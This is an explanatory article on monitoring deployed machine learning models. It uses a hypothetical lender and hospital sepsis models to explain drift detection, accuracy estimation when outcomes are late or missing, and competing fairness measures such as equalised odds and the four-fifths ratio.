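# Monitoring Deployed Models for Fairness and Faithful Explanations

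## What a monitor of a deployed model records

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, a policy or a hospital bed. A model is deployed when its outputs are used in real decisions. Its operators have good reason to keep measuring it, because applicants and the economy change, and a model fitted to last year's cases does not usually adjust by itself. This repeated measurement is called monitoring. A program called a monitor does most of it, computing figures from the deployed model's records and raising an alarm when a figure crosses a limit.

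Engineers monitored software for crashes and slow responses long before machine learning became common. Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri (2024) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* that these checks are not enough for a machine learning system, because it can run without error while its model loses accuracy as conditions change. For example, a lender's servers can return a correctly formatted score for every applicant, on time, for months after the scores have stopped predicting who repays.

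### One application, from form to outcome

A hypothetical lender scores 10,000 loan applications a month, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups differ in race, sex or another characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination.

In March, a lender's model receives a loan applicant's income, existing debt, length of credit history and number of recent missed payments. It returns a score of 0.14, its estimate of the probability that the applicant will default. The lender denies everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.20 and approves the rest, so this applicant gets the loan. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) also describes credit denials as the result of a predicted default probability and a cut-off, with no human between the score and the decision.

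The system writes a log entry at the time of each decision. A useful entry contains an application number, the time, the model version, the four inputs, the score, the threshold in force and the decision. The threshold needs its own field because the lender sets it and can change it without changing the model. The logged inputs must be the values the model received. If a data feed starts sending monthly income where the model expects annual income, the archived application form will look normal, and only the logged input will show the fault.

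The outcome field, which records what later turned out to be true of the case, is empty at first. Suppose the lender counts a loan as good if the borrower has not defaulted within twelve months. Somebody then has to match the repayment record to the log entry by application number, and a March loan's entry is not complete until the following March. A second March applicant scores 0.27 and is denied. That applicant's outcome field will stay empty because there is no loan to repay. The lender does send the applicant a notice with the reasons for the decision, and the log should keep a copy.

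### Which fields each monitor needs

What the lender can measure, and how soon, depends on which of these fields it has.

| What the monitor tracks | What it needs | Earliest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the inputs | Inputs, now and from an earlier period | Same day |
| Change in the scores | Scores, now and from an earlier period | Same day |
| Accuracy | Scores or decisions, and outcomes | Months later, for approved loans |
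| Fairness between groups | Decisions and group membership, and for some measures outcomes | Same day, or months later where outcomes are needed |
| Which inputs drive the scores | Inputs, and a working copy of the model to query | As soon as someone re-runs the model |

The top two rows take little effort to record, but it is easy to read too much into them. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and a monitor that reads only inputs can miss the kind that matters most. In a recession, the lender's applicants may look the same on paper as before but repay less often. The input monitor then raises no alarm even though the model's predictions get worse. Conversely, an advertising campaign may bring in many young applicants with short credit histories, and the input monitor will raise an alarm even if the model scores them accurately.

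*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) also says that a shift in scores is visible without outcomes but does not establish that accuracy has fallen. It reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources. Input drift is among the properties they monitor most often, but only two sources monitor changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. This is probably in part because outcomes are so hard to get. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes monitoring methods that depend on true outcomes as attractive but often infeasible for that reason.

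Monitoring for fairness requires a record of each applicant's group membership, which the model itself may never receive as an input. Suppose the lender approves 72 per cent of group A and 52 per cent of group B, which comes to 70 per cent of all applicants. If approvals in group B then fall to 32 per cent, 200 more people in that group are denied every month, but the overall rate falls only to 68 per cent. Without group membership in the data, a monitor can detect only that two-point drop.

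Even a complete log is not enough for attribution, which means dividing one output among the inputs. The entry for the denied applicant contains four inputs and a score of 0.27, but it doesn't show which input lowered the score. A common way to find out is to run the model again on altered versions of the application, for instance with the applicant's debt replaced by that of a typical approved borrower, and see how much the score changes. No log contains these altered applications, because nobody submitted them. A lender that retires a model in June and deletes it can therefore no longer work out what drove the model's decisions in March.

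### Baseline, window and alarm limit

If the lender approved 64 per cent of applicants last month, it cannot tell from that figure alone whether something is wrong. To set an alarm, the lender has to choose a baseline, a window and an alarm limit. The baseline is the earlier data or figure with which the live figure is compared. The window is the period, or the number of cases, over which the monitor computes the live figure. The alarm limit is the largest difference between the live figure and the baseline that the lender will tolerate.

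These choices can decide whether an alarm goes off. Suppose a lender sets a limit of five points on changes in the approval rate, which starts at 70 per cent and falls to 68, 66 and 64 over three months. Against a fixed baseline of 70, the alarm goes off in the third month. Against a rolling baseline, which compares each month with the one before, the difference is only two points each month, so the alarm never goes off while the decline continues at that pace. Naveed and colleagues observe more generally that the same measure can lead to different operational conclusions under different baselines and limits. Both baselines are reasonable here. The rolling one is good at catching a sudden break, such as a failed data feed, and does not set off repeated alarms about a change that everyone already knows about.

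The choice of time window involves a similar trade-off. A monthly window gives the lender 10,000 cases, but a fault that begins on the second of the month can affect nearly all of them before anyone sees the figure. A daily window is faster but holds only about 330 applications, about 33 of them from group B, so that group's approval rate will vary widely by chance. Some monitors recompute their figures with every new case. Naveed and colleagues decline to rank this real-time monitoring above scheduled monitoring because, they argue, the right choice depends on how quickly the evidence arrives and how bad a failure would be. The lender waits a year for the outcomes it needs to measure accuracy, so recomputing that figure every second would add almost nothing.

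People make most of these choices, even where the alarm is automatic. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, selecting measures is mostly manual, setting baselines and limits is partly manual, and detection and alerting are mostly automatic. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause, since it is the same whether a drop to 64 per cent comes from a recession, the advertising campaign or the income feed.

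### Accurate, fair, faithful

The lender's monitors provide evidence on three separate questions: whether the model correctly predicts who will repay, whether its decisions treat the groups fairly, and whether the lender's explanation of a decision is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model behaved on that case.

A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would approve both groups at about the same rate, but its decisions would predict nothing. A model can be accurate over all 10,000 applicants and still be poor on group B, because group B is only a tenth of the total. Faithfulness concerns the explanation, so a faithful explanation doesn't show that the decision was good. If the model had relied on a postcode that closely tracks race, a faithful explanation would include the postcode.

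In American lending, a creditor that denies an application must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the rule, which requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The consumer finance regulator withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation, but the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain. Shanklin and colleagues trace the notices to two purposes. A creditor that must give its real grounds is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who learns those grounds can correct an error or apply again with a stronger case.

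Neither purpose is served if the reasons merely sound right. Suppose the notice to the applicant with a score of 0.27 cites high debt, which any loan officer would find plausible. Suppose also that giving this applicant a typical approved borrower's debt lowers the score only to 0.26, while giving them a typical credit history lowers it to 0.15. The notice is then plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant spends a year paying down debt, applies again and is denied again.

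Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in terms that later work has largely kept. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and believes it describes the model's reasoning.

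Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Staff may therefore find explanations helpful even when the explanations are not true of the model.

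*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that most evaluations of language models' explanations of their own answers still measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

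The lender will have tested its model before using it, most likely on old loans whose outcomes it knew. It measured accuracy only for those borrowers. Its comparison of groups A and B depends on who applied in those years and on the threshold it planned to use. If it moves the threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 in June, its figures on approval rates will be out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation of a particular case, so a test on a sample of old applications can't establish whether the explanation of a new denial is faithful.

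US bank regulators take a similar view of models in general. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for validating a model before its first use in most cases, then comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as products, clients and markets change. It states that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. The guidance is not binding, and it covers models like the lender's but not generative AI. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is a narrower concern than whether an applicant got a fair decision or a true reason.

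The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, examined monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of an AI system, possibly continuous, once the system is in at least partial working operation. The definition includes the components that interact directly with the system and excludes wider social and economic trends. The paper argues against relying on tests before release, partly because such tests take place in controlled settings that miss the variety of real use, and partly because AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. The first reason applies fully to the lender, but the second hardly applies, because the lender's scoring model returns the same number whenever it receives the same application.

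The agency held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the agency classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. The resulting catalogue lists what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails. It focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

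The first gap the report lists is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Some of the complaints apply closely to the lender. Participants did not know how to set baselines and the thresholds for acting on a deviation, and they lacked reliable outcome data to check a model against. The report sorts monitoring into six categories (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts), none of them specific to fairness or faithfulness. The lender's question about accuracy would come under functionality, and its questions about fairness and faithfulness would have to go under compliance, human factors or large-scale impacts.

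Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those 78 report an evaluation in live production, and 24 report one that was offline or under controlled conditions. The remaining 45 report no formal evaluation, and most of them are the websites of monitoring tools.

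## Measuring accuracy when outcomes arrive late or never

If a lender approves 100 borrowers with an average predicted default probability of 5 per cent, about five of them should default. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe this simple accuracy check in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* and note that a lender can run it only after the outcome period ends, which takes twelve months in the running example. Until then, the lender can look for changes that might have made the scores wrong, or try to estimate accuracy from the scores themselves. It can never run the check on applicants it denied, because they have no loan from it to repay.

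Suppose the lender approves 7,000 of March's 10,000 applicants and denies the other 3,000. If everyone got a loan, 1,000 would default, 250 from the approved group and 750 from the denied group. The lender will eventually learn about only the 250 defaults in the approved group.

### Three kinds of drift

Input drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in who applies, such as the increase in people with short credit histories after the advertising campaign. The scores stay correct as long as people with a given credit history repay as often as before.

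The outcome rate can also change. Suppose a rival lender tightens its rules and the people it turns away apply here instead, doubling the share of applicants who would default from 10 to 20 per cent. Applicants who will default still resemble past defaulters, and those who will repay still resemble past repayers. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how this kind of change, called label shift, makes a model's probabilities wrong. The odds of default across all applicants have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' theorem each applicant's odds rise by the same factor. The applicant with a score of 0.14 now has a true default probability of 0.27. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, but the lender approves some whose true default probability is above its threshold of 0.20.

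A lender can sometimes detect label shift before any outcomes arrive. In the invented figures, the model denies 75 per cent of future defaulters and 25 per cent of everyone else, or 30 per cent of all applicants. If the denial rate rises to 35 per cent and those two percentages still hold, the share of defaulters must have doubled. But an advertising campaign could also push the denial rate to 35 per cent. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that methods that correct for label shift assume it has occurred. Its own protocol tests a changed default rate as one of several possible explanations, but the test uses observed defaults, so it can't be run before outcomes arrive.

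Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a recession might double the default rate among people with the same income, debt and credit history.

Real cases can be hard to classify because an input and its meaning can drift together. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new company then enters the market and runs an enquiry on everybody for marketing purposes. Enquiry counts rise, but the extra enquiries don't reflect higher risk, so the scorecard overstates every applicant's risk until someone fixes it.

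### The population stability index

Lenders commonly measure input drift with the population stability index. They divide an input into bins, compare the share of applicants in each bin with the share at baseline, and add up the differences:

index = sum over bins of (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share ÷ baseline share)

Here is the calculation for length of credit history after the advertising campaign. The last column gives the default rate in each bin when the lender built its model.

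| Credit history | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 10% | 20% | 0.069 | 25% |
| 2 to 5 years | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 15% |
| 5 to 10 years | 30% | 25% | 0.009 | 9% |
| Over 10 years | 40% | 30% | 0.029 | 4.5% |

The contributions add up to 0.118. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

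If the model has simply learned the default rate in each bin, it predicts an average default rate of 10 per cent at baseline and 12.35 per cent after the campaign. If people in each bin repay as they used to, the lender will see a default rate of 12.35 per cent, so the predictions are as accurate as before even though the inputs have drifted. In the recession, the share of people in each bin stays at its baseline value, so the index is exactly zero, but the default rate doubles in every bin. The model still predicts an average default rate of 10 per cent, while 20 per cent of people default.

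The index is infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other. Small bins can also dominate it, which can set off false alarms, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). A bin that shrinks from 1 per cent of applicants to 0.01 per cent adds 0.046, while one that shrinks from 40 per cent to 39 adds about 0.0003. The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of applicants or bins, both of which affect how large the index gets by chance.

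With large samples, a standard significance test has the opposite fault, because it can flag a change that few lenders would care about. In a calculation by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and a common test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 per cent. They suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. The overlap for the table above is 85 per cent, a figure that a manager can understand without training in statistics. They also warn against watching only the average score, because drifts in two inputs can cancel out.

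### More alerts, unknown accuracy

A well-known case of drift in a deployed model comes from American hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model warned staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

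Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That helps explain the higher share, but having fewer healthy patients cannot by itself add 410 alerts a day. Some patients must have scored higher than the earlier ones did. We don't know whether those higher scores were accurate, because the study did not measure accuracy. Michigan still had reason to act, since even correct alerts burden an overstretched ward.

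A measure of accuracy can also mislead when the population changes. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was only 22.

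### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

A score is already a statement about how likely the model is to be right. Take three applicants with scores of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.27. The lender approves the first two, and the chances that they repay are 0.95 and 0.86. It denies the third, and the chance that this person would have defaulted is 0.27. The average of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.27 is 0.69, so the lender can expect about 69 per cent of such decisions to match the outcome. No outcomes went into that estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe the usual version, for models that pick the most probable class:

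estimated accuracy = average over cases of the highest class probability

Estimating accuracy from a model's average confidence works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 14 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.14 default. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overstate their accuracy. The standard fix is to rescale the model's outputs so that its average confidence on older cases with known outcomes equals its observed accuracy on them, then apply the same rescaling to new cases.

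Using one rescaling for all classes can leave rare classes poorly calibrated, because models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class. This also lets them estimate other measures, such as the share of true cases that a model identifies. The lender needs those measures because a model that approved everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time but identify no defaulters. In tests on natural and medical images, the method cut estimation error by 43 per cent on real-world classification tasks. Those tests mostly concerned changes in how the images were acquired, which are quite different from the changes a recession would bring.

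Another approach, importance weighting, reuses old outcomes. After the advertising campaign, applicants with under two years of history are twice as common as before, so each old case in that group counts twice. Weighting every bin in the table this way changes the old default rate of 10 per cent to the correct 12.35 per cent.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In the recession that relation changes, so these methods all fail. The lender would expect 250 defaults among its 7,000 approved loans but count 500 a year later. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, which looks for drift in attributions, concludes more generally that nobody can estimate the loss of accuracy on new data without further assumptions.

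Calibration seems risky to rely on. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. For the sepsis model, he tracked how well it ranked patients, using the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. He also tracked its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

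| Sepsis model | Ranking | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A hospital that monitored only how well its model ranked patients would have noticed almost no change in the first six months. The drop in calibration was associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not come back yet, and had little to do with changes in patient demographics. These associations come from four models and do not establish the cause. But missing inputs can be detected when the model makes a prediction, whereas sepsis outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive. Any lender can do a similar check by counting the empty fields in its log.

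### Applicants whose outcomes never arrive

The lender never sees an outcome for the 3,000 applications it denies each month. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them.

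In the invented figures, the model denies loans to 750 of the 1,000 applicants who would default and to 2,250 who would repay. The lender can't calculate either number because it sees outcomes only for the loans it approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing only on approved loans overstates a model's performance, because those loans went to the applicants a model judged least risky.

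How much the missing outcomes matter depends on why the lender denied people. If it used only the inputs in its log, it can in principle estimate the denied applicants' risk from approved applicants who resemble them. If a loan officer also turned people down for a court judgment that the log does not record, approved and denied applicants with identical entries may differ in risk. A strict threshold is a problem even with perfect records, because nobody who scored above 0.20 got a loan, so there are no approved applicants in that range to reweight.

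Lenders have long guessed the missing outcomes of applicants they denied, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it unusually well because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve a scoring model, but that using inferred outcomes to evaluate a model was more promising. Their method repeatedly draws possible outcomes for denied applicants, based on prior estimates of their risk, and averages the resulting accuracy figures. Setting approval rates this way raised profit by about 8 per cent in their results. The method depends on the prior estimates being roughly right.

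Another statistical remedy requires a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but had no influence on the decision once repayment and the other inputs are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, searched two credit data sets and found no usable shadow variable. He argues that this was inevitable because a lender trying to predict repayment will use whatever predicts it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle selective labels and input drift together. On intensive-care records, their estimates were more accurate than those from methods that handle only one. They assume that whether an outcome is observed depends on recorded features, so their method would also fail in the case of the unrecorded court judgment.

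The most convincing remedy is to approve some of the denied applicants at random. If the lender picks 100 of the 3,000 each month, each one represents 30 people, and after a year the lender can directly estimate how many denied applicants would have repaid. About 25 of the 100 will default, compared with three or four in 100 ordinary loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample very costly because of these defaults, which also damage the 25 borrowers' credit records.

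Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends picking claims with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, so that some less suspicious claims are also investigated. A lender could likewise favour applicants just above its threshold, which would be cheaper but would reveal little about applicants with very high scores.

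### Decisions that change the outcome

Recorded outcomes can also mislead when treatment changes them. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those cases. The log then shows 20 cases among 100 warnings, so the model's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, appears to be 20 per cent instead of 40. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that the better a model is at preventing harm, the worse it looks. In their simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made precision look about 65 per cent lower than it was. Kopanitsa's falling calibration slope could partly reflect the same effect, since that sepsis model sent staff real-time alerts. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining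 on such data can make matters worse, because the new model may unlearn the signals that led doctors to act.

A hospital could withhold warnings from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them, but this would deny them a safeguard that staff have come to rely on. It could also track whether fewer patients fall ill, but that depends on the season, the treatment and whether doctors trust the model as well. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding 20 prevented cases to the 20 observed gives the true figure of 40 in 100. This method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, so the hospital must have measured everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, which no test can confirm.

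Randomising treatment avoids that assumption, but it does not always reveal a fault sooner. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts hospital readmissions, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. Randomisation sped up detection when the model went wrong for patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the model went wrong for those who did not, because it left fewer of them to observe. A monitor that ignored feedback was the fastest in some simulations and among the slowest in others.

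A model can also appear more accurate than it is when its alerts influence the outcomes used to judge it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version ranked patients better than the old one at all four health systems. However, at a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch to the new version, which suggests that this distortion was small.

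A lender can produce either effect. If it phones borrowers with high risk scores before their first payment is due, some who would have defaulted will pay, and the scores will look too high. If it charges those borrowers more interest instead, some who would have repaid will default, and the scores will look right.

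## Measuring fairness on live decisions

To measure fairness, the lender computes the same kinds of figures it uses for accuracy, separately for group A and group B, and compares them. Late and missing outcomes therefore cause problems here too. A new difficulty is that the lender can choose from several figures, which often give conflicting results.

### Five ways to compare two groups

A repayer is an applicant who would repay a loan, and a defaulter is one who would not. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the lender approves. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves.

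| Measure | What the lender compares | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals ÷ applicants, which should be equal | Decision and group |
| Four-fifths ratio | Lower approval rate ÷ higher approval rate, which should be at least 0.8 | Decision and group |
| Equalised odds | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers, and approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters, which should both be equal | Decision, group, and every applicant's outcome |
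| Equal precision | Approved repayers ÷ all approvals, which should be equal | Decision, group, and the outcomes of approved loans |
| Calibration by group | Defaulters with score s ÷ applicants with score s, which should equal s in each group | Score, group, and the outcome of everyone with that score |

The four-fifths ratio comes from American employment rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the rule was still in the 2024 edition. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates.

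The lender can compute the first two measures on the day it makes its decisions. Equalised odds and calibration are harder to compute. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that they require the true outcome even for people who received a negative prediction, and the lender never sees those outcomes. Equal precision concerns approved loans only, so the lender can compute it after a year. It can also check calibration on approved loans, but only for scores up to its threshold of 0.20.

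Monitoring software can compute most of these figures automatically. Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* describes a product that compares precision, false positive rates, equal opportunity and rates of predicted outcomes between groups, and can send an alert when one of them passes a limit. But such figures can be meaningless when outcomes are missing. If the lender's log has outcomes only for approved loans, everyone known to have repaid or defaulted was approved. The true and false positive rates are then both 100 per cent in both groups, and the monitor reports perfect equalised odds.

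### A ratio that falls while error rates stay the same

In another invented example, 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would repay. The model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. Then a large employer of group B applicants closes, and the share of group B who would repay falls to 50 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the closure |
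|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 7,200 | 600 | 500 |
| Approved repayers | 5,760 | 480 | 400 |
| Approved defaulters | 360 | 80 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 56% | 50% |
| Ratio to group A's approval rate | | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 94% | 86% | 80% |

Before the closure, the lender satisfies equalised odds exactly and passes the four-fifths test. Afterwards the ratio drops to 0.74 and the alarm goes off, although the error rates have not changed. The reason is that an approval rate depends on the applicants as well as the model:

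approval rate = true positive rate × share who would repay + false positive rate × share who would default

The alarm is justified, since 60 more people in group B now go without a loan every month. But the lender cannot tell from the ratio whether its model has become worse at recognising good borrowers in group B or there are now fewer such borrowers.

The approval ratio can also stay the same while the model's errors increase. Suppose that 60 per cent of group B can still repay, but the true positive rate in that group falls to 0.7 and the false positive rate rises to 0.35. The lender now turns away 60 more repayers and approves 60 more defaulters. Its approval rate for group B is still 56 per cent, so the ratio stays at 0.82 and the monitor raises no alert.

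The closure also affects calibration. It causes label shift in group B only, raising the odds of default there from 4:6 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5. If scores were calibrated in both groups before the closure, a score of 0.14 still means a 14 per cent chance of default in group A but now means almost 20 per cent in group B.

### Why the measures conflict

When two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their approval rates is

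(true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in repayment rates

For the lender before the closure, the gap is 0.6 × 20 points, or 12 points. It is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the lender approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate.

Precision behaves similarly. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the true positive rate and divided by the false positive rate. The lender's model multiplies the odds by four, from 4:1 to 16:1 in group A (94 per cent precision) and from 3:2 to 6:1 in group B (86 per cent). To raise group B's precision to 94 per cent without denying more repayers, the lender would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.075. The model would then fail equalised odds, and it would also fail the four-fifths test because group B's approval rate would drop to 51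 per cent.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relationship to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates.

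Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They asked for calibration within each group, and also for defaulters to have the same average score in both groups and repayers to have the same average score in both groups. Call those two averages x and y. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its default rate, which for the lender is 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B:

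0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must predict every outcome perfectly. If the default rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can be met only with perfect prediction or equal rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) sums up the wider literature by noting that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

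These results are somewhat less restrictive than they sound. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that calibration and equal error rates conflict when both apply to a single output. A lender has two outputs, a score and a decision, so its scores can be calibrated while its decisions have equal error rates. The lender's figures before the closure allow for this. The arrangement is fragile, though, since one change in group B's repayment rate upset it.

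A lender might also accept small gaps between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) showed that many models can equalise both precision and error rates to within a small margin, even when outcome rates differ moderately. For example, if the lender's true and false positive rates in group B were 0.85 and 0.15, precision there would be 89 per cent, and all three figures would be within five points of group A's. But the model would have to be more accurate on group B than on group A, which is difficult when group B supplies a tenth of the data.

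### The case for each measure

Demographic parity does not depend on recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where an organisation may want, or have a legal duty, to select the same proportion of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that it rules out a perfect model. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.75, and so fail the four-fifths test that the imperfect model passes.

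The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or denials. If a lender approves 99 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the approval ratio is 0.91, which looks close to parity, but people in the second group are ten times as likely to be turned down.

The argument for equalised odds is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues add that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data. An unconstrained lender whose model is poor at recognising good borrowers in a small group can turn that group away, whereas under equalised odds the lender loses profit when its predictions are poor. They estimated the lost profit using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not default found it much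 harder to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 per cent of the profit, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent.

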